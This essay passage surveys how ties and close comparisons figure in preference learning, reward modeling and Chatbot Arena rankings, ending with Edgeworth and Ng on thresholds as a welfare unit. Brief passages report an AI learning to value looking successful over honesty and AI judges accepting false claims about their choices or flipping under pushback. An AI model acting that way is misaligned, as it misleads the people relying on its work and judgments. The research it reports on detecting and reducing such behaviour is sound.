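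A better test lets users press the "About Equal" button in both conditions but discards those answers in one. Using the answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and robot-arm tasks and made very little difference in the control problem. The button still helped when each user had a different threshold, between 0 and 2, that the robot didn't know. However, the simulated users followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret their answers. The results show how much "About Equal" answers can help if people have such a threshold, but they don't show whether people have one.

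The experiments with people did not include the "about equal" button, so participants had to choose an option every time. Fifteen people did the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 did a task with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, rating how easy each question was and saying whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several questions with options that looked the same to them, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant for driving and tossing. In those two tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the easier questions. The user studies support avoiding close comparisons, but the evidence for recording them as ties comes only from simulations without human participants.

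### Asking which comparison is easier

*Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 workshop paper, introduces a question that helps estimate the size of a difference without a tie button. A person sees two pairs of robot movements, says which pair is easier to compare, and then gives a preference only for that pair. If A and B are easier to compare than C and D, the method treats the reward gap between A and B as the larger one. The paper reports promising results for learning faster from fewer answers.

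As with forced choice in psychophysics, annotators can answer this *distinguishability query* without a personal standard for what counts as "equal". But a comparison can be difficult for reasons other than a small difference in quality. For example, the egg answer with the heat-transfer equation is hard to compare with a plain one even if one is much better.

Testing such methods on people is slow, so researchers often use simulated annotators. B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, includes one that reports a tie whenever the true rewards of two clips differ by less than a fixed amount. This rule is Luce's semiorder, with that amount as the threshold. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared the most common kind of simulated labels with those from a crowd of people, who judged simulated bodies standing, walking and running (*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement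 Learning?*). They found that simulated labels were a good substitute only in some circumstances.

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses a simulation to test how much accuracy is lost when respondents report ties instead of a correct ranking. Simulated respondents sorted options into levels and put any options that differed by less than a threshold on the same level. At the highest threshold, one measure of how well the method recovered the true ranking fell from 0.418 to 0.335. The paper calls such losses moderate, though this one is a fifth of the original value. The baseline was respondents who could distinguish every option, so forcing a choice from people who can't would not recover all of the lost accuracy.

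### Ties in language-model training

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues for using ties in language-model training. It reports that even standard datasets contain many pairs whose difference in quality is below the labeller's "discriminative resolution limit". Its method lets labellers report ties and uses them in training. Small AI models that could report ties provided better training data than large models or human experts forced to pick a winner. The paper concludes that respecting a labeller's limit matters more than using a more capable labeller.

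That conclusion attributes more of the improvement to the resolution limit than the result can establish. The method also divides ties into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad", which a forced choice can't express. If both egg answers give a dangerous instruction, choosing the less dangerous one still rewards a dangerous answer, while "Both-Bad" indicates that both should be discouraged. Some of the improvement may therefore come from judging each answer on its own merits, which would help even if the annotator could see every difference.

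*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) divides "no preference" differently. In its audit, annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option separates some failed judgments from ties, but it combines the answers of annotators who are confused with those of annotators who are sure that both answers are wrong. Annotators also had to judge mainly by correctness and use length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. Like the rule that Tversky's employer used, this can produce cycles.

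A tie button also helps to separate indifference from disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that annotators who all choose "tie" share an attitude to the pair, whereas an even split between A and B may show that they value different things. If annotators had to choose A or B anonymously, either group could produce a 50% share. Saravanan, Salla and Kota, in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes reveal the overall direction of preference, which they distinguish from lasting disagreement and from the share of people who would have answered neither A nor B.

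### Treating a tie as half a win

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use ties without a threshold. They turn each verdict into a number Z, which is 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better and 0.5 for a tie. Finer grades take values in between, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". The penalty is

−Z log P(A over B) − (1 − Z) log P(B over A)

so a tie counts as half a win for each answer, as in *SoliReward*. They object that the Rao–Kupper model adds a parameter to tune, and that a reward model has no need to predict ties anyway. Afsharrad and colleagues have since answered the first objection in part by estimating the thresholds from data.

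Liu, Pan and colleagues replace the threshold with the assumption that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population who prefer A. They call this "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition in which the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was off by one pound. To make the assumption more realistic, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer.

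The assumption fails if people who report ties still have a slight preference. In the earlier Rao–Kupper example with a gap of 1, the average label is 0.69, but 73% of annotators would choose A if they had to choose and followed their slight preferences. The two figures would match only if the preferences of annotators who reported ties were split equally between A and B.

The researchers took labels from a large reward model instead of people. The model gave a probability that A was better, and the researchers used it to generate labels with different numbers of grades. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose pairs differ from those used in training.

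| Training labels | Accuracy, Llama 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| A, B or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option gave most of the improvement. On pairs similar to the training data, all the versions were within a percentage point of each other.

However, the procedure made the tie option unusually effective. When the large model gave A a 73% chance of being better, the two-way labels favoured B 27% of the time. With ties available, the procedure chose A 46% of the time and a tie 54%, but never B. Allowing ties removed every label that contradicted the large model. Human annotators who can choose a tie still sometimes prefer the worse answer, so a tie option would probably help less with human labels.

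In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. When every pair was a tie, the reward models learned to score everything equally, which made them useless. At lower shares, accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend. Gemma's accuracy was 83.2% without ties, 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied and 82.4% with three quarters tied.

Ties made the models much less overconfident. Measured against the large model's probabilities, Gemma's predictions had an average penalty of 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with a quarter of the pairs tied. Always predicting 50% would give 0.69, so Gemma's probabilities without ties were far worse than that, even though it picked the right answer in 94% of pairs similar to its training data.

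### Ties that annotators did not record

*PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a method for finding likely ties in datasets that record none. For each pair, it estimates how likely it is that the label is correct, that the label is reversed, or that the pair is a tie, and it gives probable ties less weight in training. In a test, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs in a public dataset with pairs whose answers had equal scores. The method's lead over ordinary DPO grew as the share of tied pairs increased.

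*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a July 2026 post about an ICML paper, gives a reason for collecting ties that is unrelated to what people can notice. During training, the most honest and helpful action is usually also the one that looks most successful, so an AI system may learn to value looking successful. It could then behave badly when the action that looks most successful isn't the most honest and helpful one. Training on ties can break this association. Suppose a reward model's score is the quality of an answer plus w times its apparent success. If two answers are equally good but differ by 2 in apparent success, their reward gap is 2w. Training on a tie between them pushes this gap towards zero, which reduces w. The post reports a proof, under an assumption about stability, that such training can greatly reduce the weight on misleading features.

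Ties between answers that look clearly different are the most useful for this purpose. An annotator who rates them about equal has noticed the difference and judged it irrelevant, so the tie shows indifference rather than a failure to tell the answers apart.

### Estimating the strength of a preference

A developer can also keep the forced choice and look for other signs that a decision was close. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to learn how strong preferences are. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that B is better than C without asking for that comparison.

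Response times are hard to compare across people, because one annotator may simply read faster than another. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one person. It ranks the judgments from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict that ranking. Suppose the model gives a gap of 1.7 to the pair that took 1.2 seconds and 0.5 to the pair that took 2.3 seconds. The method adds an imaginary pair with a gap of zero and places it last. The probability of the observed order is then

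e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.42

If the slower judgment had come first, the result would be 0.17. The imaginary pair ensures that the model also learns which answer won, because a losing answer has a negative gap and would rank below zero. With only one real judgment in the group, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations, *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. The improvement disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, which shows that the times were useful. But the simulated annotators were designed to choose faster when the gap was larger. A person may also choose quickly because they don't care, or slowly because one answer is long. The method can use agreement between annotators instead of time, but this requires several judgments of each pair.

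Asking annotators directly how strongly they prefer an answer also seems to provide some information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators grade each pair. The researchers hid one annotator's verdict and kept only the pairs on which all the others preferred the same answer. The stronger the others' preferences, the more often the hidden annotator agreed. The paper notes that this is consistent with its threshold model but does not prove it. The test also excludes pairs on which the remaining annotators disagreed, where a grade such as "slightly better" might be less reliable.

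### Dropping close pairs

Many developers have instead removed close pairs from training. According to Chen and colleagues, the makers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO and kept those in which annotators had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". Qwen2's developers generated several answers to each prompt and trained on the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Both recipes date from 2024. Chen and colleagues call the practice wasteful because developers pay for judgments and then discard them.

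Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, provide evidence that discarding pairs with small preference gaps can work. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public dataset, used it to measure the gap between the two answers in every pair, and kept only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained a second reward model on these pairs and used it to train a chatbot. GPT-4 compared the chatbot's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table shows how often the chatbot won and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept.

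| Chatbot | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

With 512 test prompts, OpenLLaMA's improvement over training on all pairs could be due to chance, but the improvements for Llama 2 and Mistral with a reward model are too large to be. The researchers picked the best share after seeing the results, which inflates the figures in the last two columns. Performance generally fell when they kept less than about half of the data. They suspect that the reward model learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences from the remaining pairs.

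Lin and colleagues also report that filtering raised the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", the average probability a model assigns to its own predictions. The filtered models were therefore more confident, but their actual accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed.

Their mathematical argument for filtering is weaker than the experiments. If 55% of people prefer A, a single vote for A makes the training data look as though everyone does. The researchers calculate how far this moves the penalty from its correct average, and conclude that larger gaps reduce the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, the squared error for a pair with gap Δ is

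Δ² / (1 + e^Δ)²

This value is zero when the answers are equally good, because a vote for either one gives the same penalty. It rises to about 0.08 at a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 3. Lin and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they average two parts of the formula separately, although both depend on the gap. A simpler reason to filter out nearly equal pairs is that a single vote on such a pair pushes the two scores apart in an almost random direction.

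A less drastic option is to replace the doubtful labels. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu et al. (2026) first train a model on pairs that pass a consensus check, then use it to relabel the rest, and repeat the process.

### What close pairs can teach

Close pairs matter more as a chatbot improves. Suppose the quality of its answers has a standard deviation of 1 on the reward scale. Two randomly drawn answers will then differ by less than 1.1, the 75% threshold, in 56% of pairs. For a better chatbot whose answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the figure is 99%. A developer who drops these pairs has almost no data left to teach that chatbot to choose between its own answers.

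Some research suggests that close pairs are the most valuable ones to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that developers who train in several rounds should generally pay annotators to label pairs with small gaps rather than random pairs or pairs with large gaps.

This can be reconciled with the filtering result, because Yang and colleagues chose pairs to send for new labels, while Lin and colleagues chose which existing labels to trust. In both cases, the gap is a model's estimate, which can be small because the answers are almost equal or because the model hasn't yet learned to tell them apart. If a reward model gives both tenancy summaries the same score because it fails to detect the wrong notice period, filtering will remove an example that could correct the model, even though a lawyer could label that pair with confidence. Information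 gain is highest for pairs where the model is uncertain and the annotator is confident, but the reward gap measures only the model's uncertainty.

*From Individual to Common* (2026) presents Donkey, a dataset of pairs that differ only subtly and have no verifiably correct answer. Models trained on it did better than those trained on pairs with obvious differences in quality. Preferences that several judges shared were especially efficient training data. This makes sense if judgments of close pairs are noisy but informative. With a gap of 0.5, one judge picks the better answer 62% of the time, while the majority of nine independent judges with the same values picks it 78% of the time.

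AI judges, too, can often distinguish answers to which they give the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100, then compare the same answers directly. GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which a reference standard favoured one answer. When it compared these pairs side by side, it preferred one answer 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Even for the smallest differences, it was right 66.3% of the time. GPT-5 could have called a tie in the direct comparison, so most of the earlier ties came from the coarse scoring and not from a limit on what it could distinguish.

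With human annotators, a developer could recover such preferences by asking for a choice after each tie, as in the earlier test for random guessing. *SAM Audio* (2025) used a similar procedure to evaluate systems that separate sounds. People rated two recordings side by side and also gave a preference to break ties. They agreed with one another more, and the average difference between the two recordings' ratings grew by about 0.15 points per item. Some of this increase may have come from people adjusting their ratings to match the preference they had just given, but that alone would not explain why they agreed more. The full procedure took about two minutes per item, while a simple comparison took one. Most of the extra time probably went on the separate ratings, so a single follow-up question after a tie should add much less time.

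## What ties record in large comparisons of AI systems

Developers use people's votes to rank AI systems as well as to train them. The largest collections of such votes come from *arenas*, public websites where people compare chatbots without knowing which is which. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known, which opened in April 2023. A visitor types any request, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one of the answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. People who are unsure can keep chatting until they see a winner, or press one of two other buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Researchers often count either as a draw.

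### How a draw changes the ratings

The site first ranked models with the Elo system from chess. After each vote, it adjusts both models' ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the rating adjustment. The expected result depends on the two models' ratings before the vote, so a model rated 1,200 should score 0.76 on average against one rated 1,000. If they draw and K is 10, the stronger model loses 2.6 points and the weaker one gains 2.6. A draw between models with equal ratings changes neither rating.

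The site later replaced Elo with Bradley–Terry scores, which are more stable. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) that the site still counted a draw as half a win and half a loss for each model, so draws continued to pull the two scores together.

This makes sense if draws indicate that two models are about equally good, as in the Rao–Kupper threshold model. If equally good models draw 35% of the time, the tie threshold δ is 0.73, and the threshold model predicts the following.

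| Rating gap in Elo points | Draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 26% |
| 300 | 19% |
| 400 | 13% |

### Draws in single battles

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on votes from three arenas. The first dataset had 106,000 comparisons among 55 text chatbots, the second had 24,000 among 13 systems that search the web, and the third had 30,000 among 17 models that can interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons in each dataset were draws.

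The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once with the usual updates and once ignoring draws when updating. Draws still counted when the predictions were scored, and a system predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected results were close enough.

Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. With Bradley–Terry ratings, for example, accuracy on the web-search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The improvement was statistically significant in 18 of 23 comparisons. Discarding the same number of battles at random didn't help, so the benefit came from discarding draws in particular.

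Part of the benefit of ignoring draws may come from how Elo updates ratings rather than from what draws mean. Elo's adjustments don't get smaller as results accumulate, so new results gradually replace the effect of old ones. A draw between two closely matched models gives almost no information about which is better, but it still shrinks the lead that one had built up by winning. If a third of battles are draws, ignoring them has nearly the same effect on the order of two such models as keeping them and making every adjustment a third smaller. This would be true even if every draw came from a difference too small to notice. This explanation also fits the results, since Elo gained the most (3.0%), while Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which track each rating's uncertainty, gained only 0.7% and 0.5%.

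In a second analysis, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the requests in 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for requests rated 0 for difficulty as for other requests, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If other requests produced draws 35% of the time, the easiest would do so about 48% of the time. They suggest that almost any model can answer a very easy question, and that two models often give the same answer to a question of fact.

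The gap between the models' ratings affected the draw rate much less. When the researchers sorted all 106,000 battles by rating gap, draws were about equally common in every tenth except the one with the widest gaps, where they were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely. In the threshold model above, a decline this small corresponds to a gap of roughly 75 to 130 Elo points. That seems narrow for the most uneven tenth of battles among 55 models, although the site deliberately pairs models of similar strength.

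### Voters who reject both answers

Tang and colleagues counted "tie" and "both are bad" as the same result. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports them separately for 1.8 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" 17.0%, so voters rejected both answers in almost half of the cases where they picked no winner.

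Rejecting both answers depends on a different threshold. Chen, Zheng and Zhu assume that people do this when even the better answer falls below the quality they will accept, whether or not they can tell which is worse.

The team behind the Arena has built this into a statistical model. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, add an imaginary bad chatbot with a rating of zero and give the probability of "both are bad" as

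P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings. If both ratings are 0, voters reject both answers 33% of the time. If both are 2, they do so only 6% of the time, although the gap between the models is zero in either case.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared the same voters at different times, and it remained after they accounted for changes in the requests and the website. They conclude that people's standards rose as better chatbots became available.

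The additional rejections of both answers replaced votes for one of them. Among people who still chose a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend in 2024. This suggests that many of the people who rejected both answers could probably have said which was better.

Counting rejections as draws can make two unchanged models seem to converge. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner, and draws rise from 36% to 44% of all votes. That is about as much as rejections rose from 2023 to 2024 for 14 pairs that the researchers followed. Counting each draw as half a win would then cut the stronger model's lead from 75 Elo points to 66.

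### Tie rates across pairs of models

A second analysis of Arena votes seems to contradict Tang and colleagues. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares pairs of models instead of single battles, using pairs with at least 200 votes for one side or the other. A pair's *preference margin* is how far its split of these votes is from 50–50, so a 60–40 split has a margin of 0.10. Pairs with larger margins tended to have lower tie rates, with a correlation of −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less.

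A threshold predicts this pattern, but Davidson's model predicts it without one. The correlation is also imprecise because the paper's main analysis has only 34 such pairs. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.75.

The two findings are partly compatible because they concern different quantities. A pair's tie rate is an average over hundreds of votes, whereas a single battle either is a draw or isn't. Suppose tie rates average 13% and have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across pairs. A correlation of −0.575 across pairs would then shrink to about −0.15 across single battles. How closely two models are matched therefore helps predict their tie rate but is of little use in predicting whether their next battle will be a draw.

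That cannot be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues' risk ratios also average over thousands of battles. The definition of a tie probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* seems to leave out "both are bad" votes, since its median tie rate of 11.4% is far below 30–40%, although it doesn't specify this for the Arena data. Suppose ties fall from 20% for close pairs to 10% for distant ones, while "both are bad" votes stay at 17%. The tie rate halves, but the combined rate falls only from 37% to 27%.

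The two analyses also measure closeness differently. Tang and colleagues used ratings, which summarise a model's results against every opponent, and these were still changing as the votes came in. The other analysis used the preference margin, which comes from the votes on the pair being compared. Two models with equal ratings can have a 60–40 split against each other, so they would count as close by rating but less close by preference margin.

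*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also calculates what ties cost an evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better. It takes a pair whose margin is smaller than those of 90% of pairs and asks how many votes would reliably reveal the better model. The answer is 186 when the evaluator ignores ties, 300 when each tie counts as half a vote for each side, and 385 when every tie counts against the same model. (The paper's general formula, 2.63 divided by the squared margin, gives about 149, 239 and 304, which are in nearly the same proportions.)

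The increase from 186 to 300 overstates how many extra votes ties require. The calculation treats every vote as a full win or loss, but a tie counted as a half-vote adds no randomness to the difference between wins and losses. With a tie rate of 21%, an evaluator who needs 186 decisive votes has to collect about 236 in total. Counting the other 50 as half-votes changes neither the winner's lead nor the uncertainty about it, so the evaluator needs about 50 extra votes rather than 114.

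### What a threshold on the answers predicts

Voters compare two answers, not two models, so a just-noticeable difference should apply to the answers. The gap between two models is an average over many requests, and it can be zero even when the gap on every request is large. The table shows three pairs of models under the Rao–Kupper formula with δ = 1.

| Pair of models | Gap on recipes | Gap on tax questions | Average gap | Ties |
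|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46% |
| One slightly better at both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Opposite strengths | 2 | −2 | 0 | 22% |

The models with opposite strengths are equally good on average, yet they tie less often than the pair in which one model is better at everything. So if the threshold applies to answers, ties need not depend on how close the models' ratings are. Ties should be more common wherever two answers are alike, whichever models wrote them, most obviously on very easy questions and questions of fact. Tang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against a threshold on models but not against one on answers.

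This may also explain why one tie parameter doesn't fit the Arena data. Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to 1.37 million votes, 20.4% of them ties, on 3,455 pairs of chatbots. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, both models predicted ties with errors of more than 10%. When the researchers let the parameter vary from pair to pair, the errors fell about a hundredfold. However, one of the models they highlight has 2,580 tie parameters, enough to fit almost any pattern of ties across 3,455 pairs. The result shows that tie rates differ between equally matched pairs, but it doesn't show that people's ability to notice differences also varies between those pairs.

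There is good evidence that the gap between two models depends heavily on the request. Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a request and rate each of 130 chatbots for that request alone. They then predicted 41,507 new votes. The usual overall ratings gave better predictions than treating every result as equally likely, and switching to ratings for each request brought a further improvement several times as large.

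These ratings still don't measure the two answers a voter saw. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) measured answers more directly, using 5,103 battles between chatbots that search the web. For each request, GPT-4.1 listed the facts a good answer should contain, 12.5 on average, and checked which of them appeared in each answer. When voters called a tie, the difference between the two answers' scores was most often near zero, as expected if voters call ties when the difference between answers falls below a threshold.

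Many ties were nevertheless between answers with different facts. The researchers treated scores within 0.07 of each other as equal. They chose this limit so that ties would divide about evenly among answer A scoring higher, answer B scoring higher, and neither. In about two-thirds of ties, therefore, the scores differed by more than 0.07, or roughly one fact or more out of 12.5. Voters may have missed the additional fact, or read it and not cared. Facts are also only one part of what makes an answer good. Even when voters preferred one answer, it had the higher fact score only a little more than half the time.

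### Choices that annotators don't recognise

An experiment on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that somebody has switched one's choice, suggests that people's explanations of why they called a tie may be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online and had each choose the better of two chatbot answers for 20 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked why it was better, but four times per person the page showed the rejected answer instead.

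Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their switches. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer for being "specific and accurate".

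Despite these results, the participants may still have been able to tell the answers apart. They had only one answer in front of them and had to compare it with their memory of the other, whereas someone who calls a tie can look at both. They also had no tie button, so the experiment doesn't show which pairs they would have called equal. Some of the original preference also survived, since in 34.5% of the switched cases the participant's reasons fitted the answer they had really chosen, compared with 21% that fitted the substitute. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either answer.

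The experiment shows that people can sincerely justify a verdict they never gave. If a developer asks annotators to explain their ties, some may similarly say that two answers contain the same information when they had only skimmed them.

Participants in the experiment agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many forced choices are close. If they and the original annotators were equally reliable and had the same values, each would have picked the better answer about 67% of the time, below the 75% convention for a just-noticeable difference. Differences in taste would also lower agreement, so each person's choices could be more reliable than this.

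Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest margins, and two reward models lost nearly all of their ability to separate good answers from bad ones. Reversing the labels on the 30% with the largest margins did much less damage. If people had labelled the close pairs by guessing, reversing those labels would have made no difference, because reversed guesses are still random. The labels must therefore have contained information, as Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence answers did.

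### How often AI judges call a tie

In the web-search battles, voters called 20.5% of pairs a tie and rejected both answers in another 11.4%. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same battles, and it labelled only 4.25% as ties, a figure that includes cases where both answers were poor. In 1,102 battles, it chose the answer the voter had rejected.

GPT-4.1 was instructed to call a tie when two answers cited the same sources and contained nearly identical information. People can also call a tie when they find two different answers equally useful, but GPT-4.1 had little reason to do so under these instructions. Its tie rate therefore doesn't by itself show that it has a finer threshold than people do.

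The number of ties also depends on the format of the question, as we saw earlier with GPT-5's coarse scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, an AI judge tied 59.8% of one set of pairs when it scored each answer separately and 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly.

AI judges sometimes call more ties than people do. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 13,952 comparisons of arguments. People called a tie in 14% to 18% of them, depending on whether they were judging logic, rhetoric or the argument's contribution to a debate. With some prompting methods, AI judges called a tie in more than 60% of cases.

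Judges also disagree about which pairs are ties. According to *MindTailor* (2026), which presents a chatbot for emotional support, a 2023 study of chatbot evaluation found that two people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when the researchers left them out. Pairs of *MindTailor*'s own three AI judges similarly agreed 66% to 76% of the time with ties and 82% to 91% without them. Some increase is inevitable, since chance agreement is more likely with two options than with three. But a threshold also predicts disagreement about ties. In the Rao–Kupper model with δ = 1, two annotators judging equally good answers each call a tie 46% of the time, but both do so only 21% of the time.

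An AI judge's verdict can also be unstable. Wu asked 15 AI models to choose between two answers and then falsely told them, without any pressure, that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Many of the corrections depended on the model's earlier reasoning still being in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a choice at first, the share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Disagreement had a far larger effect, with the typical model changing its choice 91% of the time when Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider.

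### How many ties a threshold could explain

Ties in which people did not reject both answers make up 52% of the draws on Chatbot Arena and 64% of those in the web-search battles. A just-noticeable difference can therefore plausibly explain at most about half to two-thirds of arena draws. This assumes that people who reject both answers are applying a standard of quality, as the shift from choosing a winner to rejecting both suggests. If many of them also can't tell which answer is worse, the limit would be higher.

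The true share is probably well below this limit. Some of the remaining ties are between equally good answers, such as two correct replies to a simple factual question. Others come from people who notice a difference but don't care about it, can't rank the answers, or haven't read them properly. The fact scores can't be used to separate these groups. If two answers contain the same facts, there may be no difference to notice, and if one contains more, the voter may have noticed and ignored it. Unnoticed differences could therefore explain nearly half of all draws in the arena data, or almost none.

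Narrowing this range would require a second judgment of the same two answers, which arenas rarely collect. In the data behind *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, more than 99.9% of requests appeared only once per pair of models. An arena could ask people who call a tie to choose anyway, as in the earlier test for random guessing, and compare their choices with other visitors' votes on the same answers. It could then point out the main difference between the answers and ask again. People who had missed the difference might choose a winner, but those who had seen it and didn't care would have no reason to change their votes.

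## The threshold as a unit for comparing different people

An arena gives every vote the same weight, whether a visitor found one answer slightly clearer or thought the other was dreadful. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a short answer about eggs and 40 strongly prefer a longer one. The short answer wins the vote, but the longer one might do more good in total. To find out, we would have to compare how much the 40 would gain from the longer answer with how much the 60 would lose.

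People's choices don't seem to show how one person's utilities compare with another's. In the standard theory of preference, utilities only rank a person's options, so if utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit someone's choices among three answers, 0, 1 and 100 fit them equally well. Choices between gambles can fix the relative sizes of one person's gains, but multiplying all of that person's utilities by ten would still leave every choice the same. If those utilities were then added to other people's, that person would almost always decide which option had the highest total. Adding different people's utilities therefore requires a common unit, and some economists have proposed the just-noticeable difference.

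### Edgeworth's smallest perceivable pleasure

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth adopted the principle, in *Mathematical Psychics*, that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". An amount of happiness is then the number of perceivable steps above zero, multiplied by how long the feeling lasts and how many people have it. One person three steps above zero for an hour counts as much as three people one step above zero for an hour. Fechner's postulate treated all of one person's steps as equal, and Edgeworth extended this to steps felt by different people.

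Edgeworth argued that no one can prefer one just-perceivable increment of pleasure to another. The preferred increment would have to contain more pleasure, so it would consist of at least two perceivable increments, not one. He admitted that this was not a proof. The argument assumes that any extra pleasure would add another perceivable increment, which is what Stevens denied about sensations. Edgeworth compared his principle to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we are equally undecided between them. He thought people agree to act on that rule too, although they would find it hard to give a reason.

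Using the threshold as a unit affects how money should be divided between people. Suppose that people notice a 2% change in their weekly spending. By Fechner's count, an extra $100 a week moves someone living on $200 up about 20 steps, while losing $100 moves someone living on $2,000 down fewer than three. The combined number of steps rises if money moves from the second person to the first, and it is highest when they have equal amounts. But if one person notices a 2% change and the other notices only a 4% change, the total is highest when the more sensitive person has about two-thirds of the money.

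### Ng's weak majority criterion

Yew-Kwang Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, derived Edgeworth's unit from a premise about majorities. The argument begins with *finite sensibility*, the fact that nobody notices arbitrarily small changes. Ng then adds a criterion for when society is better off. If nobody prefers y to x, and at least half of the people prefer x to y, then x is better. (For an odd number of people, one fewer than a majority is enough, provided that at least one other person is no worse off in x.)

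The threshold gives us a common unit for comparing two people, Maya and Tom. If we measure each person's utility in units of their own threshold, each notices a change only if it is larger than 1.

- Raise Maya's utility by 1.01 and lower Tom's by 1. Only Maya notices, so society is better off.
- Raise Maya's by 1 and lower Tom's by 1.01. Only Tom notices, so society is worse off.

If social welfare changes smoothly, raising Maya's utility by exactly 1 and lowering Tom's by exactly 1 must leave it unchanged. One of her steps is therefore worth one of his, however well off either of them is.

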